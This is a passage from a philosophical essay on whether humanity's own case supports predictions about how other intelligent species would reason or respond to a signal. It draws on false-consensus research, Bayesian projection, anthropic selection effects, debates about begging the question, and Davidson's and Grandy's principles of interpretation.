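Psychologists have studied a more modest form of this inference, in which students predict what other students will do. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, and those who refused estimated 33%, so each group thought it was in the majority. In another of their studies, students who expected extraterrestrial life to be discovered by the end of the century thought this view was more common among their peers than the doubters did.

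Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect. They also asked the students to judge the personalities of one person who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, while those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. The researchers' explanation was that people see their own choices as appropriate to the circumstances and the opposite choices as revealing something about the person. If so, we should be suspicious when the source premise seems obvious, because our own response to a signal would tend to look like what the situation calls for rather than a product of human nature.

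*Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, a 1990 paper, found that the effect was larger on questions people could interpret in more ways. People err partly because they don't notice that others may not see the same options. A message from an unknown civilisation leaves much more room for interpretation than a request to wear a sandwich board. Another species might not even recognise our transmission as something it can answer.

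### Dawes's defence of projection

Ross and colleagues treated the effect as a bias, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students were right to treat their own choices as evidence. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his reasoning with an urn of 100 chips. Each chip is red or blue, and every possible mixture is equally likely. Before drawing a chip, we should expect 50% of the chips to be blue. If we draw a blue one, mostly blue mixtures become more probable, the all-red urn becomes impossible, and the expected share of blue chips rises to 67%. More generally, after *n* draws of which *k* are blue, the expected share is very nearly (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

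A student who knows nothing about the others is like someone who has drawn one chip. By this rule, a student who agreed to wear the board should expect 67% of students to agree, and one who refused should expect 33%. Their actual estimates averaged 62% and 33%. The two groups gave different estimates because they had different evidence, and both could have been reasoning well. Dawes (1999) adds that correlation is symmetric. If a high overall frequency makes an individual case more likely, an individual case is evidence of a high overall frequency, even when that case is one's own.

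Krueger and Clement doubted that people were following Dawes's rule. They had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimate how many participants had agreed. The students then imagined meeting first one participant, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed. After twenty, the rule gives an estimate of about 95%, and a student's own preference should shift it by less than 5 percentage points. But students who would have worn the board estimated 67%, and those who would have refused estimated 52%, a gap of 15 points.

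Another 97 students did the same task with chips and made the opposite mistake. Three quarters of them still estimated 50% after drawing a blue chip. People seem to give their own case too much weight, even though they give a single chip too little. Warnings did not help in an earlier experiment in the same paper, where 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry". Some read an explanation of the bias beforehand, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, and some did both, but all of these groups still projected too much.

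Even so, what little accuracy the students' estimates had came almost entirely from projection. The estimates correlated weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and the correlation fell to 0.01 when the researchers statistically removed the influence of each student's own answers.

According to an article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the effect is much more pronounced among people in the minority. Dawes's rule itself also misleads them more. If 90% of students would refuse to wear the board, a student who refuses and follows the rule estimates that 67% would refuse, which is 23 points too low. A student who agrees and follows the rule estimates that 67% would agree, which is 57 points too high. Both have reasoned equally well. They could find out which of them is unusual only by surveying other students, and we have no such survey of intelligent species.

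### The calculation for one species

The same method also works for species. Let *p* be the share of intelligent species that would do A, for example answer the signal. We don't know *p*, so we describe our uncertainty with a probability distribution. A convenient choice is Beta(*a*, *a*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*a*−1). It is symmetrical, so at the start we expect half of all species to do A, whatever the value of *a*.

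Suppose we observe one species, our own, and it does A. We apply Bayes's rule by multiplying the density by *p*, because that is the probability that a randomly chosen species does A. The result is a Beta(*a* + 1, *a*) distribution, and the expected share is its mean, (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1).

| Value of *a* | Assumption about intelligent species | Expected share after one species does A | Expected share after a second also does A |
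|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Probably nearly all act alike | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Every value of *p* is equally likely | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | Probably fairly evenly divided | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The middle row is Dawes's urn. When *a* is 0.1, there is about an 80% chance, before we observe anything, that *p* is either below 0.1 or above 0.9. One observation is very informative because it suggests which. When *a* is 10, there is more than a 90% chance that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so we learn little from observing one species, just as we would from a single toss of a coin we already believe is roughly fair.

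The value of *a* therefore represents how alike we assume species to be. In fact, (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1) is also the probability, before we observe anything, that two species chosen at random would make the same choice. Someone who ends up expecting 92% of species to answer must have started out 92% confident that any two species would agree. Our own case told them which choice to expect, but the assumption that species agree was there already. (Whether a person who chooses a small *a* has begged the question is a further issue.)

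One case cannot tell us which value of *a* is right, because the probability that the first species does A is one half for every value of *a*. We would need a second species, as Kant's comparison did. If the second species made the same choice as the first, the odds in favour of 0.1 over 10 would rise by a factor of 1.75, and if it made a different choice, they would fall by a factor of about 5.7.

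The result also depends on how we divide up the options. Suppose that in the contact case, which has three options, we consider every division of species among them equally likely. We then start by expecting a third of species to answer, and observing one that answers raises this to one half rather than two thirds. A longer list of options would lower the figure further.

### Why eight billion humans count as one case

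Humanity counts as a single case, even though there are about eight billion of us. Suppose that every human would answer the signal, and that we counted each person as a separate draw from the urn. Dawes's rule would then put the expected share of answering species within about one part in eight billion of 100%, which hardly anyone would accept. Counting many members of one species as separate cases repeats Ayer's mistake of counting many observations of one person as separate cases.

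Humans are not independent samples, because they inherited the same type of body and brain from common ancestors and increasingly share a culture. Two astronomers on different continents who both favour silence have probably studied the same physics and read the same protocols. Whatever led one to that view has probably influenced the other.

Statisticians have a formula for this problem, which also arises when a survey interviews many people from the same village. Let ρ be the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them. Then *n* people from one group count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent observations, which can never exceed 1/ρ. If 90% of the variation in how intelligent beings respond to signals lies between species, eight billion humans count as about 1.1 observations, and if only half does, they count as about two. To measure ρ, we would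 need to observe at least one more species.

Results from the ultimatum game suggest that customs can produce large differences between people with the same kind of brain, but they don't show how much difference another kind of brain would make. Cases of convergent evolution, where separate lineages arrive at the same trait, are more independent of each other than two humans are, though all known cases come from one planet.

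Shared ancestry also makes Mill's inference reasonable. It makes humans resemble Benham's lumps of gold, so one person can learn a lot about another from their own case. For the same reason, agreement among humans is weak evidence about anyone who does not share that ancestry.

### Who asks the question

The calculation treats our species as a random draw from all intelligent species. But we are considering our own case because we are the ones asking, and only some kinds of creature ask such questions. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, in which the way we get our evidence makes some cases more likely to be observed than others.

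Suppose that species that would do A ask about other species with probability *r*, and that the rest ask with probability *s*. Among species that ask, the share that would do A is then *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*). If *r* and *s* are equal, this share is *p*, and the earlier calculation stands. But curiosity might make a species more likely to answer a signal and also more likely to ask about other species. If *r* is ten times *s*, then even when only 10% of all species would answer, 53% of those that ask would. Our own willingness to answer would then be weak evidence that answering is common. And if only species that would do A ever ask, we were bound to find that we would do A, for any *p* above zero.

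Selection is a more serious problem for the likeness premise than for predictions about a particular choice. Any creature that asks whether others reason as it does must be able to think about reasoning, so our having this ability is almost no evidence of how common it is. Our preference about whether to stay silent is less affected, because we could have preferred silence and still asked the question.

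Reasoning from the human case is less vulnerable when applied to contact than in most other uses. The distant astronomers have already recognised a signal from strangers, so they have been through much the same selection as we have, and we only want to know what species like that would do. Using the human case to explain why the whole Galaxy is quiet can't be defended this way, because that explanation has to cover all intelligent species.

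Another difficulty is whether to treat ourselves as a random species or as random individuals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that we should each reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum applies this assumption to civilisations that fill their galaxies. Such a civilisation might occupy a billion planets, each with as many inhabitants as Earth. If even 10% of civilisations did this, all but about one in a hundred million individuals would belong to one of them. We do not, so Olum concludes that either our picture of how civilisations develop or this way of reasoning is mistaken.

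The physicist Alexander Vilenkin proposed that we should instead regard ourselves as a typical civilisation, which the Beta calculation does by counting each species once. Olum doubts this. He imagines you are invited to join an experiment that puts people in groups of either 10 or 1,000, with equal numbers of each. You should expect to be in a large group, since about 99% of participants are. If the same reasoning applies to species, how we would act is better evidence about populous species than about the typical species.

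Olum also considers the idea that only members of small civilisations worry about such matters, because the large ones settled them long ago. He objects that this reasoning could make any observation worthless. When he wrote, physicists were still looking for the Higgs particle, and had concluded from failed searches at low masses that its mass must be higher. Civilisations that have found the particle no longer wonder about its mass, so if physicists had compared themselves only with civilisations that were still wondering, their own failure would have been guaranteed and they could have learned nothing from it. Discounting the human case therefore requires a reason to think that asking a question and doing A are correlated, as they might be if both come from curiosity, and not just the fact that some creatures don't ask it.

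### Earth as the only known case of life

Estimates of how common life is also rely on a single case. The Drake equation, which Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, sets out, estimates the number of civilisations in the Galaxy with which we could communicate:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the average rate at which stars form, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of planets per system that can support life. f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life appears, f_i the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligent life, f_c the fraction of civilisations that develop technology for sending signals, and L the length of time for which they send them. Astronomers can survey stars and planets, but Earth is the only known example of a planet with life, intelligence or signalling technology.

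Anyone who asks about f_l, the fraction of suitable planets where life appears, lives on a planet where it did, whether that fraction is one half or one in a trillion. Life on Earth therefore shows that f_l is above zero but gives almost no evidence of how large it is. It would be a mistake to update a Beta distribution for f_l as if Earth were a randomly chosen planet.

Life started early on Earth, as we would expect if life starts easily. But this is good evidence for that only if a later start would also have left enough time for intelligence to evolve. Suppose that intelligence usually takes about four billion years to evolve from the first cells, and that planets rarely stay habitable for much longer than that. Then almost every planet with astronomers would have had an early start, however rare life was.

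The human response to a signal is better evidence about other species than life on Earth is about life elsewhere. Anyone asking these questions must come from a planet with life, but need not be inclined to answer strangers. In both cases a second example would be much stronger evidence than the first. We could have existed and searched Mars whether or not it had life, so our existence doesn't guarantee that we would find any there. Life on Mars would count as a second case only if it had started separately, because microbes that had travelled from Earth on a meteorite would share our ancestry.

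## Whether the inference begs the question

We know of no other intelligent species, so anyone who treats the human case as evidence has to assume something about how alike intelligent species are. Critics object that this assumes the conclusion. Whether they are right depends on which of two competing philosophical accounts of begging the question is correct.

### Two tests

In 1999 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed that an argument begs the question if a person's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion or on their reason for believing the conclusion. On this account, whether an argument begs the question can depend on who makes it, as Ritola (2009) illustrates in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*. Someone decides that Jones is a bachelor because he looks like one, infers that he has never married, and forgets how the idea arose. If they later explain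 that they think Jones is a bachelor because he is a man who has never married, they beg the question, whereas someone who gives the same answer after reading the municipal registers does not.

Sinnott-Armstrong mentions reasons as well as beliefs because of cases like this one. A lawyer presents strong evidence that a client is innocent, then closes by arguing that the client is innocent because she is innocent. The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on what anyone in court believes. But the premise and conclusion of the closing argument are the same statement, so the lawyer has no reason for the premise apart from the reason for the conclusion.

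Biro and Siegel (2006), in *In Defense of the Objective Epistemic Approach to Argumentation*, think the test should be whether anyone could reasonably believe the premises without relying on the conclusion, whatever people actually believe. Their main example, from the philosopher David Sanford, is the argument that all the members of a club attended the University of Texas, Twardowski is a member, and so Twardowski attended the University of Texas. Suppose a bylaw restricts membership to people who went there, but the person arguing has never heard of it and has simply asked every member, including Twardowski. Sanford and Sinnott-Armstrong say that this use of the argument begs the question. Biro and Siegel reply that the person may have begged the question but the argument does not, because someone who knew the bylaw could reasonably believe that all the members attended without first finding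 out whether Twardowski did.

Ritola keeps both accounts, and both matter for the argument from our own case. Someone who believes that other species share our curiosity only because they have always pictured aliens that way fails Sinnott-Armstrong's test, but they could fix this by finding better reasons. Critics usually make the more serious charge that there are no better reasons to find, because nobody has reason to accept the premises without already accepting the conclusion, as in Sanford's example when the club has no bylaw.

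### Circles of other kinds

In a sense, the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion, but most valid arguments don't beg the question. Ritola's example is the argument that all pieces of metal expand when heated, this is a piece of metal, and so it will expand when heated. We can support the general premise from other scientific knowledge without ever having heated this piece. The four-premise argument from our own case is also valid, but that alone doesn't make it beg the question.

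The logicians Henry Aldrich and Richard Whately offered the following argument as a model of induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones: "The magnets I have observed, along with those I have not, attract iron. These are all the magnets there are, so all magnets attract iron." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives Alexander Bain's objection that the first premise asserts what needed proof, that the unobserved magnets attract iron. The likeness premise would have the same fault if we accepted it by declaring that the intelligent species we have not met are like our own.

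Using a rule of inference to defend that same rule is a different matter. For example, the argument that induction has mostly worked so far, and will therefore mostly work in future, is itself inductive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, James Van Cleve argued in 1984 that this is not a vicious circle. The argument's premises don't include the claim that induction is reliable, and in his view people can use a reliable rule to reach a justified belief without first knowing that it is reliable.

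A common objection is that bad rules can defend themselves in the same way. One example is counterinduction, the rule that whatever has mostly happened will mostly not happen. Counterinduction has mostly failed, so by counterinduction it will mostly succeed. David Papineau concedes that the inductive argument for induction would convince neither a sceptic nor a counterinductivist. He thinks it can still help people who already trust induction check that their beliefs fit together.

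An argument can also be circular because it relies on a faculty to show that the same faculty is reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window by going to look. Suppose many such checks show that 97% of people's perceptual beliefs are true. The claim that perception is reliable is not among these findings, yet we accept them only because we trust perception. Alston argues that the findings can still justify a belief that perception is reliable, provided that seeing a goldfinch justifies believing it is there without any earlier proof that sight works. They could not persuade anyone who really doubted their senses.

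Many philosophers find this too generous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has a reliable fuel gauge but does not know that it is reliable. Whenever it reads full, for example, she concludes both that it reads full and that the tank is full. She infers from many such agreements that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank another way. Alston himself later admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same kind of argument.

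Van Cleve and Alston both asked whether we may trust our own ways of forming beliefs. The argument from our own case also depends on another species reasoning as we do, and a person could trust human reason completely without knowing whether that is so.

### The objection by definition

One version of the charge concerns the word "rational".

1. A species is rational only if it reasons as we do.
2. A species that reasons as we do would, in our situation, choose what we would choose.
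3. So it is true by definition that a rational species in our situation would choose what we would choose.
4. A statement that is true by definition tells us nothing about what any actual species will do.

The prediction is therefore empty.

Hardly anyone openly defines the word this way, but people can get the same result in how they defend a prediction. Ritola describes someone who is sure that a government follows a certain policy. When a disclosure suggests otherwise, they infer that it is false, then treat its falsity as evidence that the next disclosure is false too. Someone who predicts that intelligent aliens would answer us could likewise say that any species that failed to answer was not truly intelligent, and then nothing we observed could count against the prediction.

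Stich (1985) gives the first step some support in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* He suggests that whenever we attribute beliefs and desires to something, we presuppose that it is like us in relevant ways. If so, we assume some likeness as soon as we say that the distant astronomers believe our signal is artificial.

We can avoid the problem by stating the prediction conditionally and leaving out the word "rational". For example, if a species wants above all to survive, believes that answering would get it destroyed, and avoids doing what it believes would defeat its main aim, then it will not answer. Working out such conditionals can tell us something new. In the game with the invented payoffs, most people would have to calculate how much each side must trust the other before holding back becomes the better choice.

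We can't apply the conditional to an actual species until someone shows that the species meets its condition. If the condition is that the species reasons exactly as we do, the prediction follows, but we could almost never use it. A weaker condition is more likely to be met, but then we have to check that the prediction still follows.

P. F. Strawson separated the two questions in much the same way for induction. He held that induction is rational by definition, because fitting our beliefs to the evidence is part of what we mean by "rational", but he treated its continued success as a matter of fact about the universe. We could likewise grant that our reasoning is rational by definition, but whether another intelligent species reasons that way would still be a matter of fact.

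### The objection by premise

Other critics accept that the prediction has content, but say that we have no independent ground for it.

1. To accept the source and likeness premises, we need grounds for believing that the traits behind our choice come from intelligence and not from humanity.
2. Only a second intelligent species could give us such grounds, and we know of none.
3. So if we accept these premises, it is because we already believe that intelligent species have these traits.
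4. To believe that is already to believe that the species in question would choose as we would.

If all four steps are true, the argument from our own case begs the question by Biro and Siegel's test as well as by Sinnott-Armstrong's.

Step 2 is too strong. Comparing two rational species would be the most direct way to separate what is due to reason from what is due to being human, but there are others. We can study the problems themselves instead of the creatures who solve them. For example, anyone who wants to work out a star's distance by watching it from two places needs some geometry. We may also learn from animals whose ancestors split from ours before either had much of a brain, and from general principles of choice, if we can show that any agent that ignores them would lose something it wants.

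The same distinction applies to choosing a small value of *a* in the Beta calculation, which assumes that species are alike. The choice begs the question if someone makes it because they are sure intelligent beings think alike, but not if they make it because they have repeatedly seen separately evolved animals solve the same problem in the same way.

Support of this kind often makes the human case unnecessary. Once we have shown that measuring the distance to a star requires geometry, the fact that human astronomers use geometry adds little. The human case is then useful mainly for suggesting what to look for and showing that an intelligent species can have the trait.

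Our own case can still help when, as with lumps of gold, we have independent evidence that a trait varies little but don't know what form it takes. If we somehow knew that all species with radio telescopes respond to strangers in the same way, we could infer their response from our own. This argument would not beg the question, because our reason for expecting species to agree would not depend on what we expected them to do.

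### The objection by method

The most far-reaching version of the charge is about where our standards of rationality came from.

1. We judge whether an action is rational by standards of good reasoning.
2. Humans arrived at those standards by fitting rules to the inferences that humans find acceptable.
3. The standards therefore describe what humans accept, and not what reason requires of everyone.
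4. So when we say that we would do A because it is rational, we can mean only that humans, on reflection, approve of A.

The source premise contrasts being rational with being human. If step 4 is true, we cannot draw that contrast, and anyone who relies on it has assumed that what humans approve of matches what is rational.

Step 2 comes close to a theory of Nelson Goodman's. David Hume had asked what entitles us to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, approaches this question through deduction. He says we justify a deduction by showing that it follows a valid rule, and we justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the deductions we accept. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admits that this looks "flagrantly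 circular" but calls the circle virtuous, and he thinks we justify induction the same way.

Suppose we adopt the rule that whatever has always happened will happen again. A woman of 39 has been under 40 on all her birthdays, so by this rule she will be under 40 on her next one. Nobody accepts that inference, so we restrict the rule.

Goodman writes of the inferences that "we" make and accept, and he allows that there may be several equally valid sets of rules. If another species accepted different inferences, it could follow his procedure and arrive at different rules, which would have the same kind of justification as ours.

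In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a similar idea to argue that experiments cannot show humans to be irrational. He was responding to studies like one by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, which Stich describes. They showed people four cards, each with one half covered, and asked which halves they had to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right. Five of the 128 university students in one group got this right. But when the question was whether every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp on it, 22 of 24 people in one experiment knew which envelopes to turn over.

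Cohen thought the rules psychologists use to mark such answers wrong could come only from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, organized into a system. But a description of people's underlying ability to reason has to come from the same intuitions, much as a linguist describes the grammar of a language by asking native speakers which sentences sound right. The ability must therefore match the rules. On his view, people who give wrong answers may be careless, untrained or misled by the question, but they still have the ability, just as people who make slips of the tongue still know their language.

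Cohen meant to defend human rationality, but his argument would make it harder to infer anything about other species. If humans count as rational because the standard of rationality describes human intuitions, then a species with quite different intuitions would count as rational by its own standard. Both species would be rational, but we could not predict one's choices from the other's.

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already given reasons to doubt Goodman's account that also bear on Cohen's. They point out that people accept some bad rules as well as the inferences that follow from them. For example, many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, taught the same thing in his logic textbook, which says that if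 a die has been thrown very many times without a given face appearing, the chances of that face grow "stronger and stronger".

People make a similar mistake about medical treatments. Stich and Nisbett give figures in which 581 treated patients recovered and 83 did not, while 287 untreated patients recovered and 41 did not, so 87.5% of each group recovered. Many people shown data like these conclude that the treatment helps, because most treated patients got better. People who make this mistake are prepared to endorse the rule behind it, so on Goodman's account both the rule and the inference are justified. Stich and Nisbett conclude that agreement between rules and accepted inferences, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be justified. They acknowledge having better evidence that people follow bad rules than that people would endorse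 them on reflection.

Cohen could call the gamblers careless or untrained, but that would be a strange description of Coppée, who was setting out the rule for his students. Stich and Nisbett anticipate a better answer from a follower of Goodman, that perhaps only the rules that survive teaching are justified, since teachers can often talk people out of a bad rule by showing that it conflicts with their other beliefs. Stich and Nisbett propose instead that the judgement of experts plays a central part in justification. Neither suggestion determines which species should do the teaching or supply the experts.

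Their examples do weaken step 3 of the objection. We can test the gambler's rule by recording thousands of spins of a roulette wheel and counting how often a number comes up after a long absence. A creature with different intuitions could keep the same record and would get the same result. This makes it more plausible that the rules of probability hold for everyone. The same argument does not extend to rules about how to treat strangers, because no record of that kind could settle them.

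The doubt that we relied on human standards to interpret the record applies equally to everything anyone has ever inferred, including the objection by method itself. Whoever raises that objection infers a conclusion from a claim about where our standards came from. If human standards show only what humans accept, we have no reason to think the conclusion is true rather than merely acceptable to humans. In any case, we cannot prove our most basic rules without using them. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the Tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but refuses to conclude *q*. Achilles keeps adding premises, but the Tortoise still won't draw the inference. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, agrees with epistemologists who think that reasoning can be permissible even when nobody could present it as an argument without begging the question.

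This reply entitles us to keep using our own reasoning, but it does not show that another species reasons as we do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends basic rules of reasoning on the principle that a practice is innocent until proven guilty, and says we value our rules partly because they are ours. Another species could defend its own rules in the same way, even if they differed from ours.

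The reply also fails against more selective doubts. A person can trust arithmetic and logic and still suspect that our sense of what we owe a stranger is peculiar to humans. That suspicion does not undermine itself, because a person can reach it without relying on that sense.

### Whether assuming difference is safer

The claim that another species would think quite unlike us is also about creatures nobody has observed. Showing that our curiosity comes from being primates, and not from being intelligent, would require comparing two rational species, just as showing the opposite would. Anyone who makes the claim only because they feel that aliens must be very strange is also begging the question.

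We have good reason to expect some difference. Suppose we list ten habits of reasoning and give each an independent 80% chance of being shared. The chance that the other species shares all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it very probably differs from us somewhere. Yet each habit is four times as likely to be shared as not, and sharing all ten is more likely than any other particular combination. The chance that the species lacks only the third habit, for instance, is under 3%. We can therefore be almost certain that the species will differ from us without being able to predict any particular choice it would make.

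The figure of 80% is invented, and a sceptic might prefer 50%. That would be a reason to make no prediction. To predict the opposite of what we would do, we would need a reason to think that humans are unusual in that respect. In the Beta calculation, learning that our own species does A never lowers the share of species we expect to do A.

Sometimes we can trace a habit to something in our past that other species need not share, such as living in small groups of relatives. Then the better guess is that they differ from us in that habit. Neither likeness nor difference should be the default for every trait. Refusing to guess is often reasonable, but people deciding whether to answer a signal have to act on some estimate of what the sender is like.

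### Counting, self-protection and greetings

We can predict that the distant astronomers can count without defining intelligence to include counting, which would make the prediction empty. They have picked up our transmissions and ruled out natural causes. This probably required comparing frequencies, and a frequency is a number of cycles in a given time. We can give this reason without mentioning human beings, so the objection by premise fails. Marvin Minsky's argument that other minds would discover arithmetic is another independent reason to expect them to count. The objection by method is also weak, because although our arithmetic may have begun with human intuitions, a receiver designed with bad arithmetic won't work, whoever builds it.

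The evidence that another species can count isn't conclusive, since a creature might tune a receiver by comparing continuous quantities, as a musician matches two notes by ear without counting vibrations. But incomplete evidence need not be circular, and the prediction that the species can count doesn't beg the question by Biro and Siegel's test. Someone who makes that prediction only because counting comes naturally to humans still begs the question by Sinnott-Armstrong's test.

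The prediction that the species protects itself is also defensible if we keep it vague. It would be empty if we called a species rational only when it tried to survive. We can avoid this by claiming only that a species with long-term aims will usually do better at achieving them if it survives. Natural selection gives an independent reason to expect such behaviour, because a lineage that did nothing to avoid destruction would probably have died out long before it built a telescope. This also answers the objection by method, since creatures can evolve to protect themselves without meeting any human standard of rationality, as bacteria do when they swim away from some poisons.

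We can't infer from these arguments what the species protects, how it does so, or whether it would regard a radio signal as a threat. Honeybee workers die in defence of the hive, and another species might care similarly little about individuals. People who predict that the astronomers will fear us, as we would fear them, have added an assumption from human psychology. Without independent evidence about what the astronomers believe, that assumption begs the question.

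The prediction that the species sends greetings is the hardest of the three to defend. Hardly anyone thinks that a rational being must be friendly by definition, though people can make the prediction empty by insisting that a silent civilisation isn't truly advanced. The objection by premise is much more damaging. A radio telescope is evidence that its builders listen, but not that they want to talk. It is unclear whether natural selection would favour sending greetings, since a species that announces itself might attract either partners or enemies. Even humans have rules requiring them to wait before replying. Most people who expect a greeting seem to assume that intelligent beings want company, which is what they need to show.

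The objection by method also applies here. Players in fifteen human societies disagreed about whether to accept a generous offer of money, so our finding a greeting reasonable is poor evidence that reason requires one. The reply that doubting all human reasoning is self-defeating does not answer this objection, because we can doubt our views about greetings without doubting the rest of our reasoning.

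The usual argument for predicting greetings therefore begs the question by both tests, though the prediction might still be true. Someone could also argue without circularity that a species would probably send something if it wants to exchange knowledge, expects strangers to be harmless and can transmit using few resources. But the astronomers cannot tell from their radio telescope whether a species meets the first two conditions.

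## Whether anything intelligent must reason as we do

Expecting another species to share a trait only because we have it begs the question, but several philosophers think reasoning is an exception, because nothing could have beliefs and goals unless it reasoned largely as we do. If they are right, we don't need a sample of intelligent species to support the premise that other species reason like us, just as we don't need to survey bachelors to learn that they are unmarried. The premise would be empty if it were true only because of how we chose to define "mind", so its defenders have tried to derive it from what it takes to understand anybody.

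### Davidson's argument from interpretation

The best-known attempt is Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), which asks whether other thinkers could have concepts so unlike ours that nobody could translate their language. One quick answer is that noises we cannot translate are not speech. Davidson believes this, but he wants to argue for it rather than assume it.

In an example from W. V. Quine, an interpreter is among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the example to explain Davidson's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows.

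1. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. The speaker says "Gavagai!" because it means that a rabbit is there and because he believes that one is.
2. The interpreter starts out knowing neither the meanings nor the beliefs. At most, she can tell which sentences he accepts as true.
3. She can work out the meanings only by making an assumption about the beliefs. She supposes that he believes what she would believe in his position, and that his beliefs are mostly consistent.
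4. Anyone she succeeds in understanding will therefore turn out, by her standards, to be right about most things and to reason largely soundly.
5. If she cannot understand someone's words, she cannot attribute detailed beliefs to them either.
6. So nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

Philosophers call the assumption in step 3 the principle of charity. Davidson insists that interpreters make it out of necessity, not kindness, because they could not begin interpreting without it.

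Under the principle of charity, an interpreter should still attribute a false belief to a speaker when what she knows about him makes a mistake more plausible than a difference in how he uses words. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, and differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have misidentified the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

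Davidson considers whether we could learn of a wholly alien language through intermediaries. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating, since if they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them. This seems to dismiss the possibility too quickly. If Saturnians regularly returned from meetings with Plutonians knowing where to find ice, we would have good evidence that Plutonians talk, even if we could not translate their language.

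The six steps concern what an interpreter can judge, but a species might think even if no one could interpret it. Davidson has a further argument against this possibility. An alien set of concepts would have to belong to a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate, and he thinks we have no idea of truth that is independent of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. An adequate theory for German, stated in English, must yield sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which "snow is white" translates the German sentence. But this is a test of how we state in English when German sentences are true, and it doesn't follow that a sentence must have an English translation to be true.

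Davidson holds that if we can make no sense of the claim that conceptual schemes differ, we can make no sense of the claim that they are the same. So even he does not conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts, and someone who cites him in support of the likeness premise claims more than he does.

Other critics doubt that an interpreter can infer a speaker's beliefs from her own. *Charity in Interpretation* (2021) objects that when the two do not share a culture and a history, the interpreter has to interpret the speaker's beliefs before she can attribute them. She has to know what his position is before she can ask what she would believe in it. The difficulty would be worse with the distant astronomers, because the two sides would have no nearby object, such as a rabbit, that both could see.

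In *On the very possibility of mutual intelligibility*, the historian of science G. E. R. Lloyd suggests that we can make progress with puzzling statements from other cultures by revising our own terms, rather than forcing the statements into those terms or declaring them incomprehensible. Davidson could accept this, but it makes his argument less useful for prediction. If interpreters may change their own concepts until translation succeeds, then a species we can interpret need only reason in a way we could learn to follow, not necessarily as we do now.

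### Grandy's principle of humanity

In *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), Richard Grandy argued that charity can lead an interpreter to attribute the wrong beliefs. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party, but he is out of sight in the garden. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul right would say that Paul was talking about the man in the garden, but Paul has no way of knowing about that man. It makes much more sense to say that Paul has made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him.

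Grandy therefore proposed a principle of humanity, under which we interpret speakers so that the relations among their beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar as possible to our own. Dennett's version, quoted in Lander University's *The Principle of Charity*, is to attribute the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (2008) argues that Grandy's criticism works against Quine's form of charity but not against the form Davidson later developed. Davidson also allows for mistakes we can explain, as the yawl example shows.

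Grandy's principle allows for more error than a simple rule of maximising agreement, but it relies more on human psychology. An interpreter who follows it supposes that another creature's desires lead to action in the way that ours do. This is a good policy for interpreting other humans. If we used it to interpret another species, we could not then cite the interpretation as evidence that the species thinks as we do, because we would have assumed the resemblance from the start.

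### Ideal rationality or ourselves

Dennett thinks we predict what others will do by asking what an ideally rational agent would do in their position, whereas Stich thinks we ask what we would do. Stich (2011) sets out both views in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*.

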